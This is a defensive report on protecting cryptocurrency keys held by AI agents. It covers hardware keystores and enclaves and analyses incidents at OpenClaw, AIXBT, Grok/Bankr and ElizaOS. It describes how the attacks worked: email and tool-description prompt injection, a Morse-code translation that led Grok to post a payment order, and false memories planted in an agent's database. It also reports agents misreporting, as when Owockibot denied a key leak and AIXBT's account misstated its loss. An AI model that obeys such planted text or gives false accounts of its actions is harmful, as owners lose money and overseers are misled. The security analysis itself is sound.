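# Protecting the money and keys held by autonomous machines: secure wallets, hardware enclaves and the ways they fail

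## Keys, wallets and who might take an agent's money

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that chooses and carries out actions without a person approving each step. Some agents now hold cryptocurrency and use it to buy data, trade tokens or pay other programs for small services. Unattended machines such as Bitcoin ATMs hold it too. Cryptocurrency suits software because, as Allen, Anchuri and colleagues note in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), an account needs no registration or identity papers. But there is also no bank to question a strange payment or recover the money, so the safety of an agent's money depends on one secret number, the private key, and on whatever decides when a program may use it.

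### One payment, from request to transfer

The private key is a secret number. On Ethereum, one of the largest blockchains (public ledgers that many computers keep in common), it is 256 bits long, or 64 hexadecimal characters, and software normally picks it at random. A one-way calculation turns the private key into a public key, and a second calculation shortens the public key to an address. The address is the last 20 bytes of a hash (a fixed-length digital fingerprint) of the public key, with "0x" in front, according to *Ethereum accounts*, a guide on the network's website. The owner can give the address to anybody, because nobody can feasibly run the calculations backwards to find the private key. The money never leaves the blockchain. The owner holds only the key, and a wallet is the software or device that stores the key and signs with it.

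A signature is a number computed from the private key and a specific message. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the message, and changing a single digit of the message breaks the match. In the guide's example, Eve can broadcast a request to send 5 ether from Alice's account to her own, but she cannot produce a valid signature without Alice's key. Eve also cannot resend a copy of one of Alice's old payments, because every transaction includes a counter and the network accepts each counter value only once.

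Suppose an agent wants a currency quote and the website selling it charges one cent. Coinbase's *How x402 Works* describes the steps under x402, a protocol for payments between programs over the web. The agent's software requests the page, and the server replies with the web's status code 402, "Payment Required", and its terms. The wallet signs a payment on those terms, and the software repeats the request with the signed payment attached. No money has moved yet. The server usually hands the payment to a facilitator, a service that checks it and submits it to the blockchain. The facilitator does not hold the funds, as Cloudflare points out in its documentation; it only broadcasts what the wallet has already signed. Once the blockchain confirms the transfer, the server delivers the quote.

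On Ethereum, a computer that receives a transaction checks the signature and whether the account can cover the amount and the fee. Valid transactions then wait in a pool. Cyfrin's *the lifecycle of a transaction* explains that the protocol selects one participant every 12 seconds to assemble the next block of transactions. Other participants validate the block, which becomes "justified" and later "finalized", according to Oettler's *Transaction Life Cycle in Ethereum*. After that, the payer cannot cancel the payment. The FTC, the US consumer protection regulator, warns that cryptocurrency payments typically cannot be reversed, and that the payer usually gets money back only if the recipient returns it.

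The signature is therefore the last point at which anyone on the paying side can stop a bad payment. An agent's signature proves only that something used the key on that exact message, possibly a program acting on a stranger's instructions. mera's *entropy keys and accounts*, a guide to software that signs for Ethereum and Solana accounts, says that a valid signature proves the key's holder approved the message, which is roughly true when a person presses a button to sign.

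### Where the key can sit

The simplest place to keep an agent's key is in a file on the agent's own computer. Sambrook and Sovio (2026), in *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows*, describe this as the most common arrangement and explain that any tool the agent can call can read the same files as the agent, so an instruction hidden in an email can cause the key to be read and sent away. A password vault keeps the key off the disk, but the raw key still enters ordinary memory when it is used, and anyone with a copy of that memory can recover it.

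A separate signer keeps the key out of the agent altogether. The agent sends a request, and another program or machine signs with the key and returns the signature. *Key Management for Autonomous AI Agents with Crypto Wallets*, a discussion on an Ethereum research forum, describes two versions. One participant proposes a cloud company's key service, which signs on request under access rules that the user sets. The opening post describes a phone that holds the key and signs only after checking a mathematical proof that the agent's published code produced the transaction. The phone design is more elegant, but nobody can yet run it for a large model. Allen and colleagues cite proving times of about a minute for networks of only 18 million parameters, thousands of times smaller than the models behind most agents. With either kind of signer, the owner can add a policy engine, which checks a requested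 transaction against fixed rules before the key is used.

The signer may be a dedicated device. A hardware security module keeps keys inside and returns only signatures. Programs refer to each key by a handle, a number with no meaning outside the current session. A hardware wallet is a small personal signing device, usually with its own screen and buttons. Its owner reads the payment there and presses a button to approve it, so malicious software on the attached computer cannot complete a payment alone.

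An enclave, or trusted execution environment, is a protected area of a processor that keeps code and data from the rest of the machine. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022), a white paper from an industry body, defines it as providing some level of assurance that outsiders cannot read the data in use or alter the data or code. These outsiders include the operating system, the system administrators and the owner of the infrastructure. Most enclaves can run arbitrary programs, which a typical hardware module cannot, so an operator can put the entire agent and its key inside one. Allen and colleagues report a performance overhead below 7% for a language model of 8 billion parameters on graphics chips with this protection.

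None of that helps a distant customer who cannot see the machine. The usual remedy is remote attestation, in which the hardware signs a statement, called a quote, about the code the enclave is running. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, calls the machine the attester and its statement evidence. A verifier appraises the evidence, and a relying party, such as someone about to deposit money with an agent, acts on the result.

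An owner can also split the key into shares held on several machines, which together produce a threshold signature without ever assembling the whole key. In the forum post's design, each of these machines also runs a copy of the agent, and the copies must agree on a payment before they sign it. An intruder then has to take over several machines, but the operator has to pay to run them all.

"Tamper-proof", a term often used for such hardware, describes a goal. NIST's *Hardware Security Module (HSM)*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency, uses the term "tamper-evident and intrusion-resistant". The Confidential Computing Consortium acknowledges that no security is absolute and says enclaves should make attacks uneconomic, which offers less protection when an enclave holds a large sum. Evaluators therefore rate devices by how much effort an attacker needs to defeat them.

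### Secrecy, correct use and control

Protecting an agent's money involves three goals that people often confuse, though any one can fail while the other two are met. Secrecy means that nobody learns the private key. Correct use means that the key signs only the payments it should. Control means that only the intended party decides what happens to the account.

Suppose an account pays out only when two keys, kept on separate machines, have both signed. If a thief copies one key, it is no longer secret, but every payment so far has been proper and the owner can still replace the key before the thief gets the other. With a single-key account, the thief can take the money as soon as they have copied the key, so the owner has to act before they use it.

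An agent can be tricked into misusing a key even when the key is safe from theft. Sambrook and Sovio, who work on hardware security at Huawei, planted malicious instructions in material that three language models read while handling documents for signature. When the key was in an ordinary file, the agent read it and printed it in 8 of 36 trials. That attack could not work when the key was behind a hardware-style interface (in most of the tests, software imitating the hardware), because there was no file to read. But the planted instructions still got the agent to request a signature on the wrong document in 18 of 108 trials, and the keystore signed it.

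A fixed check stopped the misuse. Before the agent read anything, the operator registered a hash of the approved document, and the system rejected everything else, with 0 wrong signatures in 108 trials. This works only when the operator knows in advance what the agent should sign. For open-ended jobs, the design asks a person instead. A second language model that judged whether each request matched the user's intention was no substitute. In all 60 trials of one test, it approved the wrong file because the file had a plausible name. The raw attack rates deserve less weight than the comparison, because the researchers told the models to follow all instructions and left out of the totals a fourth model that fell for only 1 attack in 48. The signatures were also on documents, not payments, although a keystore treats the two alike.

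Control of an agent's money can fail without a theft or a wrong payment. Suppose a company's agent pays suppliers through a wallet provider, and the provider suspends the account in a dispute over fees. The key is still secret and every signature was correct, but the company cannot move its money. Who is meant to have control depends on what the operator has promised. Some agents hold funds on the understanding that nobody else, including the operator, can touch them. An operator who secretly keeps a way to take over such an account has broken that promise, even if they have not read a key or made a payment.

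The goals are separate, but failing at one often leads to failing at another. A participant in the forum discussion points out that anyone who can alter the program inside an enclave can also make it reveal its secret, but knowing the secret is not enough to alter the program.

### Who might take the money

An outside thief can choose a target with only an internet connection and the public ledger, which shows the balance of every address. To take the money, the thief also needs somebody's mistake, such as a readable key file, a reused password or a key that was not randomly generated.

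An attacker can target an agent's money through the messages it reads, without breaking into any system. This is called prompt injection: placing text where a language model will read it so that the model treats it as an instruction. *Execution Is the New Attack Surface* (2026), a paper on crypto trading agents, assumes an attacker who controls some channel or retrieved content that the agent takes as guidance. The text may be in an email, a web page or the description of a tool that the agent uses. Sambrook and Sovio found that between 37% and 48% of attacks from a public collection of such tool descriptions worked against their three models. The attacker can also cause losses without receiving the money, as the trading paper notes, by persuading the agent to borrow heavily or accept a terrible price during a market shock.

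More capable models resist planted instructions better, though not reliably. *Proof-Gated Signing* (2026) describes a small trial in which Claude Opus 5.5 and a Claude Haiku model each operated a wallet through ten tasks, six of which contained planted instructions. Both ignored a forged invoice and a fake trading pool, but both proposed a deposit to a fake bridge (a service that claims to move tokens between blockchains) because the documentation they had read recommended it. A simple list of permitted recipients blocked the deposit. The Haiku model, by its own account, tried to follow two more of the planted instructions, and a safety filter in the surrounding software stopped it. Each model was run only once, which is too few to estimate a failure rate, and the researchers had told the agents that the blockchain was a test system, which may have made the agents more careful.

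The wallet provider is the company that supplies the signing service or software. It runs servers that may hold the key or a share of it, and it can send every customer an update. It can often change an account's rules or suspend the account. A dishonest employee, or an intruder who gets into the company's systems, has some of the same access.

A device's maker wrote the code that generates its keys, and a reseller could have altered or swapped its contents before the customer received it. An enclave's maker has a further power because attestation relies on its hardware. Allen and colleagues warn that nothing in the technical design stops a manufacturer working with a spy agency from issuing valid attestations for a fake enclave. That would not necessarily open a genuine enclave already running, but it could let a fake one join a network of machines that share secrets.

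The host runs the physical computer, and is often a cloud company. It starts with administrator rights and control of the hypervisor, the software that divides one machine among several customers, and it can also open the case. Published accounts differ somewhat on how well enclaves protect against physical access. The Confidential Computing Consortium includes monitoring the memory bus, the wiring between processor and memory, among the attacks its members should address. Four years later, Allen and colleagues say that designers built enclaves to withstand software attacks, and that the server versions gave up physical protection to gain speed and capacity. Their account is the safer guide because it describes the chips now in use, while the consortium was describing an ambition for the whole industry. A customer who relies on an enclave in somebody else's building therefore also relies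 on that building's physical security.

That leaves the operator, the person or company that deploys the agent. The operator starts with the agent's code, settings and passwords, and can normally switch it off and start an altered version. For most agents this is no threat, since the money belongs to the operator. It becomes a threat when other people have paid in, or have bought a token whose value depends on the agent, because they believe the agent alone controls the funds. An honest operator then has to give up this access and convince those people that no copy of the passwords survives.

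## Owockibot and OpenClaw: keys an agent could read

In February 2026, Owockibot, an AI agent with its own small treasury, published the private key to its wallet. The agent denied the leak, which cost about $2,100.

An agent's denial that it leaked a key is weak evidence. A language model answers from the text in its context, and if that text no longer includes its earlier output, it cannot check what it wrote and may give whatever answer sounds most likely. An owner who suspects a leak should search the agent's logs and public posts, and should move the money before finishing the search. Deleting the post is not enough, because somebody may already have copied the key. The owner of an ordinary Ethereum account cannot change its key, so the money has to go to a new account.

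### What OpenClaw users lost

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own computers. It can read and write files, run commands and control a web browser. It became popular in late January 2026, when it was called Clawdbot and, briefly, Moltbot. Within weeks, researchers had reported several ways to get keys and passwords out of it, and later accounts have confused some of them. Sambrook and Sovio write that OpenClaw lost private keys to an email injection in under five minutes, and they mention a software flaw, CVE-2026-25253, in the same sentence. The email case and the flaw are unrelated, and neither was a theft of cryptocurrency.

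The email case was a demonstration by Matvey Kukuy, the chief executive of Archestra. He posted on January 27 that he had emailed a prompt injection to the agent, asked it to check the mail and received a private key from the machine, in five minutes. ForkLog's *Critical Vulnerabilities Found in Clawdbot AI Agent for Cryptocurrency Theft*, which reproduces the post, identifies the key as an OpenSSH key, the kind people use to log in to other computers. Kukuy played both the attacker and the user, and his company sells security software for agents, but the result is believable because Sambrook and Sovio got other models to print a key file in much the same way.

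An attacker could exploit CVE-2026-25253, a flaw in OpenClaw, without tricking the language model. In *1-Click RCE To Steal Your OpenClaw Data and Keys (CVE-2026-25253)* (2026), depthfirst, a security company that found the flaw, reports that visiting one malicious web page could send the user's gateway token to an attacker. This token works like a password for giving OpenClaw orders. The attacker could then turn off OpenClaw's requests for confirmation and run commands on the computer. A gateway token is not a wallet key, but anyone who can run commands as the user can also read the user's key files.

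Keeping OpenClaw off the public internet did not help, because the victim's own browser made the connection, as GitLab's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026) explains. NIST's *CVE-2026-25253 Detail* (2026) lists every version before 2026.1.29 as affected. The Hacker News' *OpenClaw Bug Enables One-Click Remote Code Execution via Malicious Link* (2026) dates that version's release to January 30, two days before depthfirst published its account. depthfirst built the working attack it describes rather than finding it in use.

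A real theft did follow in February, and Sambrook and Sovio cite a news report of it as a source for the email case. That report, by The Hacker News (2026), describes ordinary malware, not prompt injection. The security company Hudson Rock found that a password-stealing program had copied one user's OpenClaw folder. The program had no special code for OpenClaw; it collected files with promising names and types. It took the gateway token and a private key that identifies the user's device to OpenClaw. Hudson Rock warns that the key could let the thief sign messages as that device. This key did not control a blockchain account either.

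Other criminals did go after cryptocurrency. Kaspersky's *Don't get pinched* reports that between January 27 and February 1 people published more than 230 malicious "skills", add-ons that teach OpenClaw a new task. Some posed as trading bots. Their instructions included installing a supposedly necessary utility, which copied browser wallet extensions and seed phrases, the lists of words that can regenerate a wallet's private keys. Users downloaded the skills thousands of times, though that is not a count of victims.

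Some users had also left OpenClaw's control page open to the internet. Jamieson O'Reilly, a penetration tester, found hundreds of these pages. Krebs on Security (2026) reports his warning that a misconfigured page lets outsiders read every credential the agent uses, including signing keys. Kaspersky explains that OpenClaw trusted any connection that appeared to come from the same computer, and that a badly configured relay in front of it made every visitor look local.

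### Why the keys were readable

An operating system usually controls which files a program can open based on the user account it runs under. An agent's tools normally run under the same account as the agent, so they can all open its key file. The operating system cannot distinguish a request prompted by the owner from one prompted by a stranger's email. Malware running under that account has the same access.

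The way OpenClaw stored credentials made this worse. OX Security's *One Step Away From a Massive Data Breach* found them in plain text in a single folder, and found that "deleted" ones could survive in backup files. Cyera's *The OpenClaw Security Saga* counted over 127 add-ons, called skills, that requested private keys or passwords, including blockchain wallet keys, and loaded them into the running agent.

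Encrypting the file gives limited protection because an agent that works unattended needs the password too. An isolated container, a walled-off environment for one program, can receive the key only while that program runs, but the key is still in memory, as it is with a password vault. Sambrook and Sovio conclude that no software-only design can remove the exposure. That is true of the machine that holds the key, but it somewhat overstates the case for hardware. Kukuy's email would also have failed against an ordinary software signer on a second computer, because the agent would have had no key file to open. Hardware adds protection if somebody breaks into the signer's computer as well.

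### A keystore the agent can call

Sambrook and Sovio's remedy, published in August 2026, puts the key in a hardware keystore and lets the agent use it through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for agents to find and call outside tools. MCP does not check who is calling a tool or what they are allowed to do with it, so the researchers built a server between the agent and the keystore to make those checks. The server connects to the keystore through PKCS#11, a long-established programming interface for such devices, so it can work with a hardware security module, a smart card or a TPM (a small security chip found in many computers).

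The device first generates a key pair internally and never releases the private key, though the public key can leave freely. An operator can also import an existing key and mark it as non-extractable, so the device will refuse to export it. Sambrook and Sovio reserve their strongest guarantee for keys generated inside the device. The OpenClaw backups show why, since an imported key may have left copies elsewhere.

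When the agent asks which keys are available, it receives an identifier for each one. The server matches this identifier to the device's own handle, which the agent never sees. Neither the identifier nor the handle contains any part of the key. If Owockibot had published a handle instead of its key, readers could have used it only if they also had access to the signing server.

To get a signature, the agent sends the server the identifier and the name of the file to sign. The server runs its checks and passes the data to the device. The device computes the signature internally and returns only the result to the server, which passes it to the agent.

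The checks depend on information fixed before the agent reads anything from outside. The server opens a session and stores the user's original request word for word. In the tests, it allowed at most 15 signatures over 300 seconds. The operator can register the hash of an approved document with a tool that the agent cannot see or call. If the agent fetches a web page, the server marks the session as exposed to outside content. The agent cannot remove this mark, and later signing requests wait for a person.

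An operator can undo all these protections by leaving a second way to use the key. Sambrook and Sovio show how to connect the same kind of device to Git, a common programming tool, so that people can sign their own work. Git then sends requests directly to the device, bypassing every check. An agent that can run commands on that computer, as OpenClaw can, could get signatures through Git, so the researchers say the agent and the people must have separate keys.

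### What the tests measured

The prototype passed its functional tests with both a real TPM and SoftHSMv2, a program that imitates a hardware keystore. The researchers ran the prompt-injection attacks only with SoftHSMv2, which has no resistance to physical tampering. This makes little difference to whether a deceived agent can get a bad signature, because the checks run outside the device. However, the tests did not measure how well any particular chip protects its key.

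The models completed all 20 of the legitimate tasks they attempted, whether the protections were on or off. The session controls withstood 80 direct attacks, which included attempts to reuse an old session key, alter a session token and sign beyond the quota.

Sambrook and Sovio then wrote three false tool descriptions meant to redirect a signature to the attacker's file. Two models followed the descriptions in 17 of 18 trials, and a third followed them in none of its 9. Every attempt failed once the operator had registered the hash of the correct document.

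In open-ended jobs, such as "process my inbox and sign what needs signing", the two susceptible models signed the wrong file in 56 of 60 trials without protection. They signed it in none of the trials under a rule requiring a person to approve any document not registered in advance. However, no person took part. The server blocked the requests when they timed out, whereas in the legitimate tasks the test software approved such requests automatically. The trials therefore show that the server does not sign these documents without approval, but they do not test whether a busy person would make the right decision. Sambrook and Sovio acknowledge that people who receive too many requests start approving them without looking, and their prototype does not limit how many it sends.

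Speed is a practical problem with the TPM. A single signature took about 341 milliseconds on the chip, against about 1 millisecond in the imitation. Having a second language model judge the request added roughly another second. Delays grew sharply when several agents shared one device:

| Agents signing at once | Imitation keystore, average delay | Imitation plus second model, average delay | TPM, average delay | TPM, failed requests |
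|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 s | 0.6 s | 1.3 s | 0 of 5 |
| 5 | 0.06 s | 6.1 s | 6.0 s | 0 of 25 |
| 10 | 0.08 s | 11.9 s | 10.9 s | 1 of 50 |
| 20 | 0.17 s | 23.6 s | 31.1 s | 67 of 100 |

With 20 agents, the TPM was so slow that sessions expired before the agents had finished signing. The researchers intend the design for occasional, valuable signatures, and these results support that use. An agent that makes one large payment a day can wait a second or two for a signature. A group of agents buying web pages for a cent each would need a faster device, such as a commercial hardware security module, which the researchers did not test.

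The prototype would also need further work before it could be used for cryptocurrency. It supports RSA-2048 signatures and ECDSA signatures on the P-256 curve, but ordinary Ethereum accounts use ECDSA on a different curve, secp256k1. An operator would need a device that supports secp256k1 and a server that can read a payment instead of a file. The design also assumes that the core of the operating system is sound and that nobody attacks the device physically or tries to infer the key from signing times.

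### A safe key and a harmful signature

A hardware keystore would have kept a wallet key out of Kukuy's email and out of the folder that the malware copied. It would have protected less against CVE-2026-25253. An attacker with the gateway token could not have copied the key but could have told the agent to request signatures, and the device signs any request that arrives through a valid session. Security researchers call this the confused deputy problem, in which a component with authority uses it on behalf of somebody who has none.

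The keystore does limit how long an attack can last. A thief with a copied key can return whenever the account has money in it, while an attacker who only commands the agent loses access once the owner shuts the agent down. That advantage is smaller for payments than for documents. On Ethereum, one signature can give a stranger permission to withdraw all of a particular token from the account, including tokens that arrive later. The permission lasts until the owner cancels it, so tricking the agent into signing once can do nearly as much damage as stealing the key.

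Sambrook and Sovio suggest extending their hash check to payments by having the operator register the amount and recipient before the agent reads the invoice. This works for an expected bill but not for a trading agent, which has to choose its own payments. The operator can set spending rules to cap a trading agent's losses, but the device will still sign any bad payment the rules allow.

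## AIXBT and Grok: agents that were made to pay

In March 2025, an intruder used the control panel of AIXBT, an automated market commentator, to make it send about $100,000 in ether. In May 2026, a wallet linked to Grok, xAI's chatbot, lost tokens worth at least $150,000 because of a stranger's post on X. Neither attacker needed a private key, because in both cases the software made the payment after receiving an order through a channel it accepted.

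### AIXBT's dashboard

AIXBT posts commentary on cryptocurrency markets on X and could make payments from a wallet. Its operators could queue messages for it through a private dashboard. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1003*, an intruder reportedly got into the dashboard at 2:00 a.m. UTC on March 18, 2025, and queued two messages telling the agent to make a transfer. The agent sent 55.5 ETH. The database values this at about $106,200, while The Block's *AI crypto bot AIXBT lost $100,000 worth of ETH* (2025) gives a round $100,000.

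The agent's account then posted that it had "got baited" into sending the money to a stranger. Protos' *‘AI’ crypto trading agent, aixbt, hacked for $100K* notes that the account also put the loss at only 30 ETH. The maintainer, who uses the name rxbt, publicly denied that anyone had tricked the agent and blamed unauthorised access to the dashboard. After that, the agent dropped the claim that it was baited and promised better security following a server migration.

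The maintainer's version is more believable. The agent's posts are generated text, like Owockibot's denial, and they got the amount wrong. rxbt could presumably see the server logs, and the team paused the dashboard and moved its keys, which fits a break-in. But rxbt also had a reason to prefer this explanation, because a break-in is less embarrassing for an AI project than an agent that pays whoever asks. The OECD's *AI Crypto Bot AIXBT Hacked* (2025) mentions both the unauthorised access and "malicious prompts", but the OECD labels the summary as AI-generated, so it doesn't independently confirm either.

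The two versions also conflict less than the argument suggests. A language model apparently read the intruder's text and acted on it, so in a loose sense the intruder did trick it. But the text came in through the same place as the operators' own instructions, so even a model designed to be more cautious would probably have acted on it. Replacing the keys was a sensible precaution in case the intruder had copied them, but it would not stop the next person who got into the dashboard.

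### Grok's reply and Bankr's payment

Bankr lets people trade and create tokens by writing to its bot, Bankrbot, in ordinary language. It automatically creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with the bot. Grok, which answers questions publicly on X, got a wallet this way without anybody at xAI setting one up.

Grok acquired its funds by accident. ForkLog's *Bankr Developers Disable Token Creation for Grok* reports that on March 7, 2025, a user asked Grok to suggest a name for a new token to be created through Bankr. Grok proposed DebtReliefBot (DRB), which became the largest of 17 tokens created through its exchanges with Bankr's bot. Trading fees went to the wallet linked to Grok's account and soon exceeded half a million dollars, according to CoinGlass' *Bankrbot ends Grok's unintentional token creation spree by disabling interactions on X*. Bankr's founder, known as 0xDeployer,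 then stopped the bot from responding to Grok, saying that Grok was not built to look after its own funds.

That block would have prevented the theft of May 4, 2026, but Bankr had left it out when it rewrote its agent. The founder admitted this after the theft, according to CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet*.

The attack began with a Bankr Club Membership token, an NFT (a unique item recorded on a blockchain). BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* reports that the attacker gave the token to Grok's wallet, which switched on the agent's full transfer capabilities. *How Grok got prompt-injected* (Rivera Campos, 2026), an article for the AI testing company Giskard, also says the token was a gift and that it lifted limits on transfers and swaps. CryptoSlate instead reports that the attacker found a membership token already in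 the wallet. If the token was a gift, a stranger could expand the wallet's powers without its owner's consent, because an ordinary blockchain address cannot block incoming tokens.

Next, the attacker replied to Grok on X with a message in Morse code and asked for a translation. The attacker later deleted the message, so CryptoSlate could not examine it, and Live Bitcoin News' *A Free NFT, a Vanishing Post, and $174K Gone From Grok’s Wallet* says nobody has recovered the exact text. The use of Morse code is therefore less certain than the transfer, which anyone can look up on the blockchain. The method is plausible, because a filter looking for payment instructions in the attacker's post would have found only dots and dashes.

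Grok reportedly posted the translation as a public reply. The reply tagged Bankrbot and asked it in plain English to send 3 billion DRB to the attacker's address. Bankrbot treated the reply as an order from the wallet's owner and made the transfer on Base, a blockchain Bankr operates on. The attacker moved the tokens to a second wallet and sold them, and the attacker's X profile disappeared within minutes.

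The attacker never logged in to Grok's X account and only had to get one sentence posted under Grok's name. Bankr said afterwards that whoever controls the account controls the wallet, but Rivera Campos says more accurately that anyone who could influence what Grok posted effectively controlled the wallet. Bankr also said that it holds no keys, but this matters little here because its software could obtain a signature on request.

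The published loss estimates differ mainly in how they value the tokens. CryptoSlate gives $155,000 to $200,000, and the OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) gives $150,000 to $200,000. BeInCrypto gives a rough figure of $150,000 but puts the value at the time of the transfer near $174,000, as does Live Bitcoin News. Rivera Campos gives a range of $150,000 to $174,000. The attacker may have received less than these estimates, since selling 3 billion of a little-traded token tends to push its price down.

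0xDeployer said that the attacker had returned 80% of the funds. On the estimates above, the other 20% was worth about $30,000 to $40,000. CryptoSlate mentions reports that the attacker kept some DRB as an informal "bug bounty", a reward for finding a flaw. The DRB Task Force, a group from the token's community, called the case outright theft and said that the attacker offered to return the 80% only after the community had obtained his personal details. Most of the money came back because this attacker was easy to identify, which owners cannot rely on in other thefts.

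### The 14 wallets

On May 19, 2026, fifteen days after the DRB theft, Bankr announced that an attacker had accessed 14 Bankr wallets. It suspended transactions and promised to repay all losses. The Merkle's *Bankr Exploit Exposes AI Trading Risks As Platform Confirms Wallet Breach* (2026) puts the loss at $170,000 or more. Bitcoinist's *Crypto AI Platform Bankr Locks Down System* (2026) says that nobody had confirmed a total and that some users reported losing as much as $150,000 from a single wallet. Yu Xian, a founder of the blockchain security company SlowMist, linked three addresses holding $440,000 to the attacker, though some of that money may have come from elsewhere.

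Both articles describe the breach as another attack on the link between Grok and Bankrbot, and both credit that explanation to Yu. But Yu's post, which The Merkle reproduces in Chinese, attributes the explanation to a reply from Bankrbot's account and adds only that the attack seems to have targeted Grok and Bankrbot. Bankr uses that account for both company notices and the bot's answers to users, so a language model may have guessed the explanation. The Merkle nevertheless presents it as Yu's analysis and adds a mention of Morse code, a detail from the earlier theft.

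Some evidence suggests that the attacker obtained private keys rather than tricking a bot into paying. Austen Allred, an entrepreneur who lost ether from a wallet linked to an AI assistant, said there was no sign that anyone else had logged in to his Bankr account. Bitcoinist takes this to suggest that the attacker got the private keys in another way. Bankr told victims to abandon their wallets, create new ones with a new seed phrase on a clean device, and check for malware. Victims need to do all that if a thief may have copied their keys, but not if someone tricked a bot. However, Bankr may have given this advice because it did not yet know the cause.

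The company confirmed the access to 14 wallets, but the method was still a guess when these articles appeared, so there isn't enough evidence to count the breach as a second successful prompt injection against Bankr.

### When the sender's name is enough

AIXBT's software and Bankrbot both used a message's source to determine whether to act on it. AIXBT's software treated anything in the dashboard's queue as an instruction from its operators, and Bankrbot treated anything that Grok's account addressed to it as an order from the wallet's owner.

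Better proof of identity would have helped in only one of these cases. An impostor used AIXBT's dashboard, and a stronger login might have kept him out. Grok's reply did come from Grok's account, so a digital signature on the post would only have confirmed that. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, NVIDIA and several universities and security companies, argues that authentication establishes where something came from, not whether it is safe or correct, so it should not automatically confer trust.

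Treating an account's posts as its owner's instructions works reasonably well for people, who usually mean it when they post an order to send tokens. Grok, however, will repeat a stranger's words when asked to translate them, and Bankrbot could not distinguish a translation from a decision to pay. Bankr has since restored a stricter block on Grok's account. This protects Grok's wallet, but the same trick could work on any other X account that has a Bankr wallet and uses a language model to write its replies.

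### False memories in ElizaOS

An agent can also treat a false instruction as genuine because it finds it in its own memory. In *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories*, Patlan, Sheng and colleagues (2025) tested this on ElizaOS, an open-source framework for agents that trade cryptocurrency and post on social networks. Agents built with it managed more than $25 million in total at the time. ElizaOS kept private keys away from the language model, in the plugins that carry out payments, so the researchers tried to make the model call the payment plugin when it should not.

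They connected an agent to an X account and an Ethereum wallet, then replied to one of its posts, asking it to transfer 0.001 ETH to "my other account". The agent made the transfer on a test network. When they repeated the request on the main Ethereum network, it sent real money.

The researchers stopped this attack by putting text from X inside markers and telling the model to treat everything between them as data, not instructions. But the defence failed if the agent's owner had recently made a genuine payment through another channel. The agent's history then contained a payment similar to the one the attacker wanted, which made the new request look normal.

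ElizaOS stored conversations from all its users and platforms in one database and gave parts of them back to the model as context, so an attacker could plant a false history. On Discord, a chat service, the researchers sent the agent a message that imitated the format of its stored conversations. It contained false instructions to send payments to the attacker's address and ended with a harmless question about flowers. The agent answered only the question but saved the entire message. When a user later asked for a transfer on X, the agent retrieved the false history and sent test currency to the attacker, who did not need to contact that user.

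The researchers also altered another agent's memory directly in its database. When a user then asked the agent to transfer funds to one address, it sent them to the attacker's instead. This attack is harder than posting a message on Discord because it requires access to the database.

Patlan and colleagues built a benchmark called CrAIBench to measure how often such attacks work. Its main test had 135 multi-step tasks, such as checking a price and then placing an order, and 564 attacks on them. They ran it on GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7. Each malicious instruction appeared either in outside data that the agent retrieved or in its supposed memory of earlier work.

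Instructions in outside data almost never succeeded against Claude Sonnet 3.7, but false memories succeeded 55.1% of the time even against the most advanced model tested. Telling the agents to ask the user before any financial transaction greatly reduced the success of attacks through outside data, but helped much less against persuasive false memories. One of these was a record that a vote was "pre-approved" and needed no confirmation.

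These percentages describe models from 2024 and early 2025, so they are a poor guide to how often the same text would work on current models. The benchmark also inserted each false memory directly into the model's prompt, whereas a real attacker would first have to get it stored, and the agent would then have to retrieve it at the right moment. The shared database is a more lasting problem, because it lets one user write text that the agent later treats as a record of its own dealings with someone else.

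Training helped more than warnings. The researchers trained Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, a smaller open model, on 2,199 blockchain tasks with added memory attacks and 3,000 ordinary tasks. The attack success rate fell from 85.1% to 1.7%, and the model did not get worse at normal tasks. The test used only single-step tasks, with 121 attacks of the kind the training was meant to counter, so it does not show how the model would do against new attacks designed to get around the defence.

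Ordinary software outside the model could have caught the redirected database payment, without any training, by comparing the recipient address the user had named with the one in the transaction. Sambrook and Sovio's proposal to register a payment's details in advance works on the same principle.

### The model as an untrusted component

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* applies that principle to agents in general. It argues that making models harder to fool will never be enough on its own, and proposes treating the model as an operating system treats an unknown program. The model may request any action, but a reference monitor, in effect a policy engine for all kinds of actions, must approve it first. Text that the agent reads cannot change the policy. Every request must also go through the monitor, because an attacker will use any route that avoids it.

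*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* recommends three kinds of protection, all hard to apply to a language model. One is to keep instructions apart from data. Computers do this by marking each area of memory as either writable or executable, so that attackers cannot easily make a program treat received text as code and run it. A language model reads everything as a single stream, and attackers have repeatedly got around markers like those in the ElizaOS experiment. Strict separation would also make agents less useful, since they often need to follow instructions they find, such as a service's documentation.

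Another is least privilege, giving an agent only the permissions its task requires. A phone app has a fairly fixed purpose, so its developer can list the permissions in advance. An agent gets its task in ordinary language, and the task may change along the way. Nobody yet has a reliable way to turn such a request into exact rules. The paper rejects using a second language model as the monitor because its decisions are unpredictable, and Sambrook and Sovio's results are further evidence against it.

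The remaining protection is information-flow control. Software labels each piece of data with its source and uses the label to restrict what the data can affect. For example, text from a stranger's post might be allowed to influence an agent's reply but not the recipient of a payment. But a model mixes its inputs, so its output has to carry the labels of everything it has read. Before long every output carries every label, so the labels no longer distinguish one output from another.

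The authors support their position with eleven attacks on agents. They find a failure of information flow in all eleven, but they made these judgements afterwards and did not test the remedies. Most of the attacks leaked data or took over a computer, and none was a cryptocurrency theft. Applying the same measures to AIXBT and Grok gives mixed results:

| Measure | AIXBT | Grok's wallet |
|---|---|---|
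| Separating instructions from data | No, because the dashboard was meant for instructions | Yes, if Bankrbot had treated Grok's replies as data |
| Least privilege | Yes, if the intruder could not change the permissions | Yes, if the wallet could receive fees but not send tokens |
| Information-flow control | No, because the messages would have carried the operators' label | Yes, if Bankrbot had treated Grok's replies as strangers' text |
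| A list of permitted recipients, checked outside the model | Yes, if the intruder could not edit the list | Yes, if the attacker's address was not on it |

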